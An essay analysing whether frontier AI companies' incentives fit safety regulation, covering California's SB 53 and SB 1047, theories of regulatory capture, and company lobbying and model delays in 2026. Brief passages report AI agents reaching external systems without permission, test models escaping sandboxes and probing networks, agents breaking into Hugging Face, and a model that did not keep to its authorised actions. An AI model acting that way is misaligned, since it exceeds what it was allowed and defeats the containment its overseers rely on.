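# Are AI Companies' Incentives Aligned with Safety Regulation?

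## What does the argument claim, and what would count as evidence?

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best-known American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Their models answer questions, write software and increasingly work as agents, which carry out long tasks with little human supervision. Governments have begun to write safety rules for these companies, and the companies take part by meeting legislators, drafting bills, publishing proposals and spending money on elections. Critics doubt that a company will help write a rule that really constrains it.

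According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*, California passed the first enforceable American rules for such models, SB 53, in September 2025. The law's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), shows what a safety rule can require. The law covers developers whose models take more than 10^26 computing operations to train (a compute threshold) and puts heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how it tests for dangerous capabilities and what it will do if it finds them. With each new model it must publish a transparency report that summarises its risk assessments and discloses how far outside evaluators took part. It must report critical safety incidents to a state office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious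 injury.

Other proposals go beyond disclosure. The Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (December 2026) lists federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation and mandatory incident reports among the leading ideas. The heads of six technology companies signed an accord with President Trump in September that covers internal and external auditors, but it is voluntary. Congress had not passed a federal AI law when CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* appeared in October 2026.

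The strongest power is the ability to block a model. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would let the government halt the deployment of dangerous models, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. A draft bill that Anthropic has circulated would require the Commerce Department to ask a federal judge first. Washington's export restrictions have already led Anthropic to halt access to two of its models, from 12 June to 1 July 2026.

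These proposals became more urgent in 2026 because companies' agents reached external systems without permission. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* describes agents that probed platforms. It also describes test models that escaped their sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, and then probed external networks. None of the incidents caused catastrophic casualties or billions of dollars in damage.

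### The argument in steps

Suspicion of the companies' motives is older than any of these laws. In November 2023 the Press Herald reported that venture capitalists, heads of midsize software companies and supporters of open-source technology saw the largest developers' enthusiasm for regulation as a ploy to lock in their lead. Three years later the complaint often runs the other way. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that Anthropic's draft is too lenient and that its business interests seem to have won out over its safety concerns. The critics of 2023 feared too much regulation and Hashim fears too little, yet both rely on roughly the same chain of reasoning:

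1. What is profitable for a frontier developer diverges from what is safe for the public.
2. Companies therefore prefer rules that they can evade, that burden their rivals more than themselves, or that suit technology they already own.
3. Companies have enough influence to get such rules.
4. The public should therefore distrust rules that the industry drafts.

In this argument, a rule is evadable if a company can meet its formal terms, or break them with little expected penalty, without doing what the rule is meant to achieve. A duty to publish a safety framework would be evadable if a company could satisfy it with a document that commits it to nothing. Economists say a company is "raising rivals' costs" when it supports a measure that hurts it because the measure hurts its competitors more.

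Any one of the four claims can be false even if the others are true. Profit and safety sometimes conflict, since testing takes time and money while much of the harm from a disaster would fall on outsiders. But they can also coincide. A developer whose agent breaks into a customer's network has a commercial problem as well as an ethical one. Where profit and safety overlap, a company may want an effective rule for purely selfish reasons.

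Even where incentives diverge, companies don't necessarily prefer weak rules. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a game between a regulator, a company that creates a general-purpose model and specialists who adapt the model to particular uses. The regulator first sets a minimum safety standard with strict penalties, and the creator then chooses how safe and how capable to make the technology. Regulation can backfire if a weak standard binds only the specialists. Appropriate standards for both the creator and the specialists commit each side to doing its share, and both can end up better off than with no regulation. This result is theoretical and doesn't describe how developers actually behave, but it shows that a profit-seeking company could rationally ask for a strong rule, provided the rule binds others too. Economists have separately studied why firms ask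 for regulation.

The claim about influence is quite plausible given what the AI industry is like. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) names three conditions that make an industry prone to dominate its regulators, and AI meets all of them: rapid innovation, companies that know much more than officials do, and concentrated resources. But companies can want a rule and lobby for it without getting it. Law professor Cary Coglianese explains in The Regulatory Review's *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture* that anyone can observe lobbying, but its influence is the difference between what regulators did and what they would have done without it, which nobody observes. Counts of industry activity, such as the 249 cases in press articles that AI Accountability Lab's *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* matched to patterns of corporate capture, therefore don't measure influence by themselves.

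The argument's remaining step, from influence to distrust, can fail because a rule can be exactly what a company wanted and still be good. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025), a critical study of how companies use safety technologies to keep regulation away, grants that these technologies may still provide the protection that companies advertise.

### Regulatory capture and how to prove it

The sceptics fear what is usually called regulatory capture, in which an industry's influence makes regulation serve the industry instead of the public. The economist George Stigler gave the best-known version of the idea in 1971, when he argued that an industry as a rule acquires its regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". His followers inferred a regulation's purpose from who gained by it. But nearly every regulation moves money from some people to others, so a search for winners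 nearly always succeeds.

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, ask for much more. In their definition, capture occurs when an industry, through its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and toward its own. A critic who alleges capture has to do three things:

- offer an account of the public interest that others could show to be wrong;
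- show that policy moved away from that interest and toward the industry's;
- show that the industry meant to bring about the move, and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

The first requirement is hard to apply because people disagree about what the public interest is. Carpenter, in ProMarket, suggests that one workable measure is the statutes that Congress has passed and the courts have upheld. This measure is useful when an agency weakens a law, but much less so for frontier AI in the United States, where the dispute is mostly over what the statute should contain.

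The requirement of intent excludes much familiar evidence, because an industry may benefit from a regulation by coincidence, through officials' mistakes, or as a by-product of a rule that serves everyone. In an 1892 letter, the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the act that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railroad regulator. He reasoned that the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision while its supervision was "almost entirely nominal". Generations of scholars have quoted the letter as proof of capture, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it proves only what one interested party expected the commission to do.

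A later claim of industry influence went wrong in a similar way. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to open more of the spectrum to broadcasters, which spared existing stations new competition. Historians commonly attribute the decision to those stations' quiet influence, but Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, report that a re-examination found essentially no evidence for this. Listeners, manufacturers and every other major interest group had also backed the decision.

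Whether a rule protects people depends on what it makes companies do, so a company's motive does not by itself show that the rule is bad. The motive is still a reason to read the rule closely, especially its definitions, its exemptions and the clauses on who checks compliance.

Capture also comes in degrees. Let B be the benefit of a rule to the public, K its cost, and C the loss that industry influence causes. Carpenter and Moss call capture weak if B − K − C is still above the cutoff that makes a rule worth having (zero, in the simplest case) and strong if it is not. Take a rule with a benefit of 10 and a cost of 4. If lobbying destroys 3 units of value, 3 remain, and the public is better off with the compromised rule than with none. If lobbying destroys 7, the result is −1, and the public should want the rule repealed or replaced. Carpenter and Moss suspect that most real capture is weak.

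Comparing federal AI regulation with no regulation requires care, because several federal proposals include preemption, meaning they would override state law. According to Hashim, Anthropic's draft would displace frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois. A federal rule of that kind could easily be better than no regulation but worse than the state laws it removes, so an assessment of the rule should count the loss of those laws against it.

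Stigler worried about industries that acquire regulation to keep competitors out. Carpenter and Moss think another form has become more common, which they call corrosive capture, where firms make rules or their enforcement weaker than would serve the public interest. They include preemption of state law among the ways firms do this. The critics of 2023 were describing the capture Stigler worried about, while Hashim's complaint is much closer to corrosive capture.

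Carpenter and Moss admit that so demanding a standard may lead them to miss real cases. One gap seems particularly relevant here. People who work at a company can sincerely come to believe that the rule that suits the company is also the best rule. If they then persuade a legislature, nobody has knowingly pushed policy away from the public interest, so the strict definition doesn't count this as capture, even though the public may get a poor law. Neither a failure to prove capture nor a company's motive is therefore enough to settle whether an industry proposal is good.

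### Evidence that separates self-interest from belief

A company might endorse a safety bill because it fears its own technology, or because it expects to evade the bill or see it hurt a competitor. The endorsement is therefore very weak evidence of the company's motive. Useful evidence is conduct that is much more likely under one of these explanations than the other.

A company's private policy requests are evidence of this sort when they come to light. AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* calls the industry's policy promises fickle and recalls that companies spent 2023 presenting themselves as "pro-regulation". Comparing a company's positions over time requires the actual texts. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that states should keep full authority to legislate "absent a strong federal law"; by October it was quietly circulating a draft that would override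 certain state laws. The two positions conflict only if the draft falls short of a strong federal law. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, quoted by CNA, found the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic's spokesperson said the draft follows a policy framework the company had already published.

Opposition to a cheap, effective rule is more telling because the company can't plausibly object to the expense. California's legislature found that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily. Making such a framework compulsory adds little work for those companies, so one that fights the requirement probably objects to the enforcement. It might instead think the rule is useless, so its stated reasons should be considered. When a company supports a duty it already performs, it gives up very little, so its support is weak evidence.

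A company's support for a rule is stronger evidence when the rule would cost it something, but that cost has to be compared with what competitors would pay. A large developer trying to raise its rivals' costs would favour a testing requirement that takes one per cent of its own budget and a third of a small developer's. It helps to ask whether the rivals want the rule too. Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation* replied to the critics of 2023 that not every safety rule amounts to capture, and that even challengers to the leading companies were asking the government to intervene.

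A company's conduct after a rule takes effect is also evidence. The company may report incidents promptly and test as it promised, or it may meet the letter of the law while it lobbies to have it overridden. Even this evidence can be misleading. Large American textile firms stopped asking for changes to the federal cotton dust standard once they had complied with it, and the economist Kip Viscusi concluded that they valued the standard as a barrier to newcomers. Carpenter and Moss object that inertia, or broad public support for the standard, would also explain why the firms stopped asking.

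Accusations of regulatory capture are poor evidence by themselves that it occurred. *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application*, a study of rulemaking at the US Food and Drug Administration, found that interest groups were more likely to call a rulemaking captured when they had not got their way.

### Should the industry help to write the rules?

These doubts also raise the practical question of how far to limit the companies' role. Chalfant (2026) set out three answers in *Debatable*, a feature of the news outlet Semafor, in April 2026, the same week that OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman published a blueprint for regulating AI.

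Jeff Hauser, who runs the Revolving Door Project, argued that companies should be "the subjects of regulation, rather than its author". He said that American corporations exist to enrich their shareholders, so their claims to serve the public shouldn't be believed, and that the AI industry's large investors make matters worse. He would still have the government collect as much information from companies as it can.

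Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, thought the main problem was government's lack of knowledge. Officials often don't know which questions to ask, while the companies know how their models behave and how well the available tests work. He thought rules that ignored this knowledge would at best fail and might do harm. He wanted government to narrow the gap in expertise, which will take time, and conceded that campaign money and the movement of people between government and industry jobs have damaged the trust that cooperation needs.

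Nathan Leamer called it a "dangerous fantasy" to regulate AI while keeping its builders at a distance, though he also wanted academics, government and voters involved. His organisation, Build American AI, is affiliated with a political fund that backs the industry. By the reasoning above, this affiliation is a reason to check his claim but not to reject it.

The three are closer than their language suggests, since all of them want the companies' knowledge to reach the government. Hauser differs over who should do the drafting. He distrusts the companies because of their profit motive, and doesn't consider whether a particular draft is any good. Chilukuri's point about expertise supports both sides. Officials who depend on a company to explain its models need that company's involvement, but they are also badly placed to notice when the explanation favours it. Moss and Carpenter cite work by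 the political scientist Nolan McCarty on this situation. He argues that policy in complex fields can seem to favour industry even when regulators are pursuing the public interest, because they need specialised information that only business has, and that the result may still be better for the public than a ban or no regulation.

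## Why would a company ask to be regulated?

Companies usually resist rules that cost them money, so when a company asks for such a rule, economists look for a gain that offsets the cost. Four papers published between 1971 and 2000 identify different gains. None is about AI, so any implications for AI developers are inferences.

### Keeping competitors out

Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that an industry can use the state's unique power to coerce to get subsidies, keep out new competitors, fix prices, or suppress substitutes for its product and promote goods that people buy with it. He expected an industry with enough political power to seek control of entry, and usually to prefer it to cash. Oil refiners, for example, had obtained import quotas, and he reasoned that they would have had to share a cash subsidy with every newcomer. Voters tolerate such arrangements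 because each of them loses too little to make learning about them worthwhile. The industry has much more at stake and can offer a political party votes and money.

Stigler's best evidence concerned trucks. In the early 1930s every American state limited their size and weight, and the railroads, which were losing short-haul freight to trucks, had reason to want low limits. He found higher limits in states where farms had many trucks, where the average railroad haul was long (trucks competed poorly over long distances) and where the roads were better. These factors accounted for about half of the variation between states in the limits for four-wheel trucks. But heavy trucks damage poor roads, so the limits reflected a public concern as well as the railroads' interests. Stigler also studied when states began to license various occupations, but he admitted those results were not robust.

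An essay in ProMarket concludes that Stigler "overclaims". The economist Sam Peltzman accepts a weaker version of Stigler's insight, according to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). He points out that a rule can improve health or safety on balance and still favour large firms. For instance, established drug companies can afford the trials that American regulators require much more easily than small innovators can.

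Stigler's account predicts that leading AI developers will favour licences and other entry requirements, and that they will try to restrict substitutes such as open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. But Stigler also observed that small firms have more influence in politics than in the market. Under the oil import quotas, for example, the smallest refiners received import rights equal to 11.4 per cent of their daily input, and the largest only 3.8 per cent. One would therefore expect AI laws to spare small companies, as California's SB 53 partly does through its revenue threshold. Such exemptions make a law much less useful for keeping out newcomers.

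Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, explain how a company can profit from a rule that costs it money too. Their model has one dominant firm and many small rivals. If a rule raises the rivals' costs, they produce less, and the dominant firm can charge more for what it already sells. The rule is profitable for the dominant firm if this price rise exceeds the rise in its own average cost. In the model, the price rise at unchanged output is

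Δp = ΔMC × s / (s + d)

where ΔMC is the increase in what it costs rivals to produce one more unit, and s and d measure how strongly the rivals' supply and the customers' demand respond to price. Suppose a rule adds 6 to the rivals' costs and s is twice d. The price then rises by 4, and the dominant firm gains as long as the rule adds less than 4 to its own average cost.

This strategy is less risky than selling below cost to ruin a competitor, because it doesn't require the dominant firm to lose money first or the rival to leave the market. Salop and Scheffman give the example of mandatory product standards, which may exclude rivals while costing the dominant firm almost nothing.

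The strategy may work less well in AI. If customers can easily switch to products the rule doesn't cover, such as foreign models, d is large and the price barely rises, so a company that wanted to raise its rivals' costs would want the rule to cover those products too. Safety testing is also largely a fixed cost, since a developer tests a model once however many people use it. Hviid and Olczak note in *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs* that the traditional theory concentrated on variable costs. A fixed cost doesn't make it more expensive for a rival to serve another customer, so it helps the dominant firm mainly by driving rivals out or discouraging them from entering. OpenAI and Anthropic could both pay for the tests, so neither would gain much over the other.

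### Unlikely allies and voluntary promises

In 1976 the economist Bruce Yandle joined a federal council that reviewed proposed regulations. He was surprised to find that industry representatives did not always oppose costly rules and sometimes feared losing them. His *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explains this with the example of laws that close bars and liquor shops on Sundays. Baptists support these laws because they disapprove of drinking, and bootleggers support them because they shut down the legal competition. The Baptists give politicians a respectable reason to pass the law, and neither group has to share the other's motive.

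In Yandle's account, regulators have their own interest in simple, uniform rules, which leave less room for mistakes and are easier to enforce. A compute threshold is a rule of this kind. Applied to AI, his theory would lead us to expect a coalition of campaigners who fear the technology and companies that expect to profit from regulation. Both groups could exist within a single company, if its researchers worry about catastrophe and its investors hope for fewer competitors. The theory can't show how much each motive contributed to a particular law. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, Yandle called his original version "perhaps novel but crude".

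Companies also restrain themselves before any law requires it. In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) argue that they may do so to forestall stricter regulation. (Economists also call this preemption, but the legal term means something different.) In a 1998 working version, Maxwell and colleagues model this as a three-stage game. First, companies choose how much pollution to cut voluntarily. Consumers then decide whether to organise and lobby for a stricter rule, which takes time and money. Finally, the companies produce and sell their goods.

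If organising is very hard, consumers will stay out of politics anyway, so companies do nothing. If it is very easy, companies would have to cut so much pollution to keep consumers from lobbying that they may not bother. In between, companies cut pollution enough to make lobbying not worthwhile. This can leave both sides better off than a political fight would, since consumers could still have lobbied and chose not to. But the model assumes the voluntary cuts are binding, and the result fails if the cuts weaken consumers' threat to lobby.

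American releases of 17 toxic chemicals fell by 40 per cent between 1987 and 1992, although no regulation required this. Maxwell and colleagues found lower releases in states where more people belonged to conservation groups, which they used as a measure of the threat of regulation. Membership might also reflect pressure from customers and employees, so this evidence is only suggestive. The experiments in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* support the theory more directly. Relatively modest voluntary programmes dissuaded voters, activists and government officials from seeking much stricter environmental rules. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry joined.

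On this account, AI developers will make voluntary commitments, preferably together, when legislation looks likely. *Self-Regulation and Regulatory Discretion* (Lyon and Maxwell, 2016) shows that this can backfire if a law passes anyway, because regulators may demand more from the companies that have already done the most. Something similar happened when California made the developers' voluntary safety frameworks compulsory. AI commitments differ from the pollution cuts in the paper's model because a company can usually rewrite its own framework.

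### Being careful alone

A company doesn't have to care about safety for any of these accounts to apply. But a company that does care may also want a law, because caution is expensive if its competitors don't share it. Suppose two developers each decide whether to test a new model carefully or release it fast, with these invented payoffs:

| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | A gets 8, B gets 8 | A gets 2, B gets 10 |
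| **A is fast** | A gets 10, B gets 2 | A gets 5, B gets 5 |

Company A does better by moving fast, whatever company B does. It gets 10 instead of 8 if B is careful, and 5 instead of 2 if B is fast. B faces the same choice, so both move fast and get 5, although each would get 8 if both were careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A law that forces both companies to be careful raises each one's payoff from 5 to 8, so both can sincerely support it.

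But each company would most like a rule that binds only its rival (10), followed by a rule that binds both (8), no rule (5) and a rule that binds only itself (2). So a company can campaign for a law in good faith, insist that it cover every competitor, and still want weak enforcement against itself. If enforcement is weak for everyone, both companies go back to moving fast and each gets 5 again. The table leaves out the public's payoff, and the amount of care that suits both companies may still be too little for the people an accident would harm.

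Two companies that face this choice repeatedly might both stay careful without a law. Suppose each is careful until the other moves fast, and then moves fast in every later round. A company that moves fast first gains 2 now and loses 3 in each later round, so it does no better than by staying careful if each round matters to it at least 40 per cent as much as the one before. But this only works if each company can see what the other is doing, and training runs are hard to observe from outside. It also fails if a company believes that winning the current round would give it a permanent lead.

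Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has made a similar case for legislation. In an essay published on 30 November 2026, he wrote that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by thezvi, quotes the essay at length.

### Pressures for and against caution

The payoffs also depend on people outside the two companies and on the people who work for them. Several pressures make moving fast less attractive:

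- **Lawsuits** make a company pay for some of the harm it causes. But a company can't pay out more than it has, so even the threat of bankruptcy is too small a deterrent to the worst disasters.
- **Customers** avoid products that might damage their own systems, though they have less reason to worry about harm to strangers.
- **Insurers** can charge careless developers more or refuse to cover them. They need to be able to estimate the risk, which is difficult for accidents that have never happened.
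- **Staff** can leave or turn down a job. Amodei says that when recruits tell other companies that they chose Anthropic for a responsible practice, those companies become much more interested in it.
- **Founders' beliefs** may lead a company to give up some profit for safety.

Some of these pressures favour safety work that is also good for business. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, sorted 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. About 39 per cent dealt with better ways to use human feedback in training, a field whose best-known technique also makes chatbots more helpful. None dealt with risks from AI systems interacting with each other, or with limiting the harm a misaligned model can do. The count leaves out unpublished work and is now more than two years old. Delaney and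 colleagues did not treat the founders' values as an incentive, partly because companies may become more driven by profit as the financial stakes grow.

Competitors and investors push the other way. Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, after an offering that raised $81.3 billion, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Shareholders in a listed company can sell as soon as its growth disappoints them. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that safety measures could cost it revenue and slow its progress relative to competitors, according to the Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker*. But a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so a company's statements to investors about its safety work are more credible than its statements to the public.

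OpenAI and Anthropic have legal structures that could weaken pressure from investors. Both are public benefit corporations under Delaware law, so their directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. This protects directors who give up profit for safety, but only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue directors who don't.

OpenAI's non-profit foundation can appoint and remove the company's directors. The conditions Delaware's attorney general set when the company restructured in October 2025 require the directors to consider only the company's mission on safety and security questions, and allow a committee of the foundation to halt a release. Anthropic announced in 2023 that a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company would eventually choose most of its board. Google and Meta have no comparable body.

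These powers could decide a dispute over a particular model if the people who hold them are willing to overrule executives they work with closely, but they can't change what a competitor does. Suppose a company's structure and the other pressures together reduce its payoff by 2.5 whenever it moves fast. Moving fast against a careful rival now brings 7.5, less than the 8 from shared caution, so two companies under this pressure will both be careful if they trust each other. If only one company is under this pressure, the other still moves fast. The company under pressure then gets 2.5 by moving fast and 2 by being careful, so it moves fast as well.

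### What two delays cost in autumn 2026

A company gives up little by calling for caution. On the day of Amodei's essay, OpenAI published its own call for limits on superintelligence, but Tech Trenches pointed out that it included no numerical threshold, timeline or enforcement body. A company gives up more by holding back a model, and both Anthropic and OpenAI reportedly did that in the autumn.

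Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do. OpenAI gave up whatever the model would have earned and gave its rivals time to catch up. But the decision is fairly weak evidence that OpenAI would sacrifice profit for safety, because a company that cared only about profit might well have done the same. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July, and a product that did this to customers would be a commercial disaster.

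Anthropic moved the start of pretraining, the long and expensive first stage of training, for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks. Mint's *Why is Anthropic delaying its next AI model until 2027?* (2026) reports that no specific security breach prompted the delay. Amodei said the company needed the time to improve its security and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably the model acts as its developers intend. UA.News' *US company Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks* reports that dozens of engineers had already moved from improving the models' capabilities to safety and security work, and that more than 100 other employees were following. It also reports that Anthropic postponed some releases and the full internal use of one advanced model.

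Mint notes that the leading American developers are often only a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead, a six-week delay would erase about half of its lead. Amodei acknowledged that smaller-scale research was continuing and would make up for part of the delay, so the actual loss is probably smaller. The company also kept selling new products, including two models released on 9 November.

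Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or can check the new one. The announcement came eleven days after the shares were listed, and they rose by about 7 per cent that morning, although index funds also had to buy the stock that day. Alberto mentions in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that some people had already dismissed Amodei's first essay on slowing down, in September, as marketing for the listing. But Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month as a risk to investors in its prospectus of 26 October, so even Tech Trenches accepts that the company delayed something. Even if the essay was timed to promote the listing, that doesn't make the delay a publicity stunt. A more mundane explanation is that part of the work protects the model's weights (its trained parameters) from theft, which shareholders would want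 anyway.

Anthropic has reported similar sacrifices before. At the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series* in 2025, Amodei said the company had delayed the first version of Claude by roughly six months because it was unsure whether the model was safe, though this too is the company's own account.

Neither Stigler's theory nor Salop and Scheffman's explains a delay that binds only Anthropic, because such a delay doesn't raise other companies' costs or keep competitors out. Maxwell and colleagues' theory might, since voluntary restraint could reduce support for measures like the ban on superintelligent AI and the temporary pause in advanced development that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had proposed. Amodei asked for legislation in the same essay. That would be a strange way to avoid regulation altogether, but it could make sense for a company that wanted a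 milder law. Genuine concern about safety would explain both the delay and the request.

Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, quoted in Common Dreams (2026), called the essay very good but said Anthropic had so far supported only one federal bill, which did none of what the essay describes. He suggested that someone write the strong bill Amodei outlined and that Anthropic then say publicly whether it supports the bill.

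## Which safety rules have AI companies supported and opposed?

Since 2022, AI companies have had to respond to several draft laws, first in the European Union and then in California. Their letters about these drafts are usually better evidence of what they want than their general statements in favour of regulation.

### Licences in Washington, exemptions in Brussels

In May 2023 Sam Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that the government should regulate his industry. Altman (2023), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, suggested "a combination of licensing or registration requirements" for models above a capability threshold. Developers would test these models before release, let outsiders test them, and publish the results. At the hearing he also proposed a new agency that, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023), would block models that could copy themselves and escape. He wanted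 oversight to focus on the few companies able to train the largest models, including his own, according to GeekWire (2023).

A month later, *Time* magazine published documents about OpenAI's lobbying over the AI Act, which the EU was then drafting. The Act puts its heaviest duties, such as human oversight and traceability, on "high-risk" systems. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) reported that OpenAI staff met European Commission officials in June 2022 and sent them a seven-page paper that September. OpenAI argued that GPT-3, its main language model at the time, was not high-risk in itself, although it could be used in high-risk ways. It opposed an amendment that would have made a system high-risk if its output could pass for a human's. It also wanted exemptions for uses such as drafting job descriptions, and permission to update a system for safety reasons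 without waiting for a new assessment.

Google and Microsoft had lobbied similarly, arguing that the strictest duties should fall on companies that apply AI to a high-risk purpose, not on those that build general-purpose models. The version of the Act that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 left out the amendment OpenAI disliked and gave developers of "foundation models" a shorter list of duties. "They got what they asked for," said Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a campaign group. OpenAI replied that policymakers had asked for its views. Because all three companies wanted much the same thing, it's unclear from the documents how much OpenAI's paper contributed.

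The dates make the *Time* story weaker evidence of hypocrisy than many readers thought. OpenAI wrote its paper eight months before the Senate hearing and two months before it released ChatGPT, so the company may have changed its mind in between. But Altman was still complaining about the Act in May 2023, when he told reporters that OpenAI might leave Europe if it couldn't comply. (He soon withdrew the remark.) More importantly, the European draft would have put duties on products OpenAI was already selling, while Altman gave no number for his licensing threshold. Congress was also much further from passing a law than the European Parliament was.

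Altman was less enthusiastic about regulation when he returned to the Senate in May 2025. He asked for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down", according to Fortune (2025).

### What SB 1047 required

California nearly adopted binding rules in 2024. State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February, and the state Senate passed it 32 to 1 in May. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), early versions would have created a state body to oversee the development of powerful models. This body, later called the Frontier Model Division, would have reviewed developers' certifications that they complied with the law, and a developer who lied to the state could have been guilty of perjury.

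The version that the legislature passed in August, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing to train, together with models that someone had made by heavily retraining one of these. It aimed to prevent "critical harms". These included mass casualties from chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. A developer had to:

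- protect the model against theft before training began, and be able to shut it down completely;
- write, publish and follow a safety and security protocol, which is the bill's name for a safety framework;
- test the model before release, and not release it if there was an unreasonable risk of critical harm;
- hire an outside auditor every year from 2026 and publish a redacted version of the audit report;
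- send the state's attorney general an annual statement of compliance signed by a senior executive;
- report safety incidents within 72 hours.

The bill also protected whistleblowers and required operators of large computing clusters to check who was buying enough capacity to train a covered model. The attorney general could sue for damages or ask a court to stop a violation. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, a developer could be fined up to 10 per cent of the model's computing cost the first time and up to 30 per cent after that. For a model at the $100 million threshold, the maximum fines would have been $10 million and $30 million.

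### Who opposed it

Most of the AI industry opposed California's SB 1047. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) describes opposing letters from Google, Meta and Microsoft, as well as one from the start-up investor Y Combinator and more than 130 founders. Google predicted that the bill would make California one of the worst places in the world to develop AI. Opponents complained most about the cost to start-ups, while supporters replied that the bill's $100 million threshold for training costs would exempt nearly all of them. Meta, which publishes the weights of its Llama models, argued that developers would stop releasing weights if the law held them responsible for everything other people did with a model.

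According to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*, a legislative analysis listed Google as opposed unless the bill was amended, Meta as having "concerns" and IBM as fully opposed. OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon, Apple and the other large companies lobbied against the bill themselves or belonged to trade groups that did, though Transformer notes that a company doesn't necessarily agree with everything its trade group says.

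Supporters of SB 1047 included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Fortune (2024) also names Dan Hendrycks, who advised xAI. Elon Musk, who controls xAI, said in August 2024 that California should probably pass the bill, but this was a personal statement, not a company letter. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned from OpenAI, also supported the bill. He told reporters that Microsoft had released an OpenAI model to a few thousand users in India in 2022 without the required approval, and that SB 1047 would have prevented this or led an employee to report it. The large companies said very little about the bill's whistleblower protections, even in long letters.

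SB 1047 exempted most newcomers, so Google and Meta would have had to pay to comply without gaining any protection from competition. They could therefore oppose this bill and still want regulation that keeps out newcomers. A company would have opposed the bill whether it cared only about profit or sincerely thought the bill was badly designed.

OpenAI (2024) sent its letter of opposition on 21 August, when the bill was close to a final vote. The company said it supported the aim of developing frontier models safely, but that federal agencies should handle weapons risks and national security, and that a patchwork of state laws would drive engineers and companies out of California. Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised any provision of the bill, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). This is slightly unfair, since OpenAI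 did object to giving state bodies enforcement powers, but it did not object to the bill's requirements for developers.

The letter's argument for federal law would be more persuasive if a comparable federal law had been on its way. OpenAI named three bills in Congress that it supported. It said one backed the federal AI Safety Institute, one widened access to research computing and one funded AI education. None would have required a frontier developer to test a model or publish a safety framework.

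### What Anthropic asked for

Anthropic (2024) wrote to the Assembly's appropriations committee on 23 July that it did not support the bill as written, but would if the legislature adopted all the amendments Anthropic proposed.

Anthropic's main objection was to "pre-harm enforcement", the state's power to sue a company for inadequate precautions before anything had gone wrong. At the time, the bill required tests that gave "reasonable assurance" against a catastrophe. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked, and that officials who had never built a frontier model might easily demand the wrong things. Its own leaders had spent months writing the company's safety framework, and they found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product.

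Anthropic wanted the state to require each developer to publish a protocol, let the developer decide what was in it, and punish developers that lied about it. If a poor protocol contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share the liability, even if somebody else had misused the model. Anthropic compared this with a terrorist who uses a laptop to plan an attack. Courts don't blame the laptop's manufacturer, because it couldn't have prevented the attack. But a developer can train an AI model to refuse to help, so Anthropic argued that it has a duty to look for catastrophic uses and take reasonable steps to prevent them.

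This is a reasonable argument for liability but a weaker one for relying on it, because a catastrophe could cost more than the developer can pay. Anthropic's proposal did allow enforcement against imminent, catastrophic risks. Otherwise, if a developer published an inadequate protocol, the state would have had few ways to act until people had been hurt.

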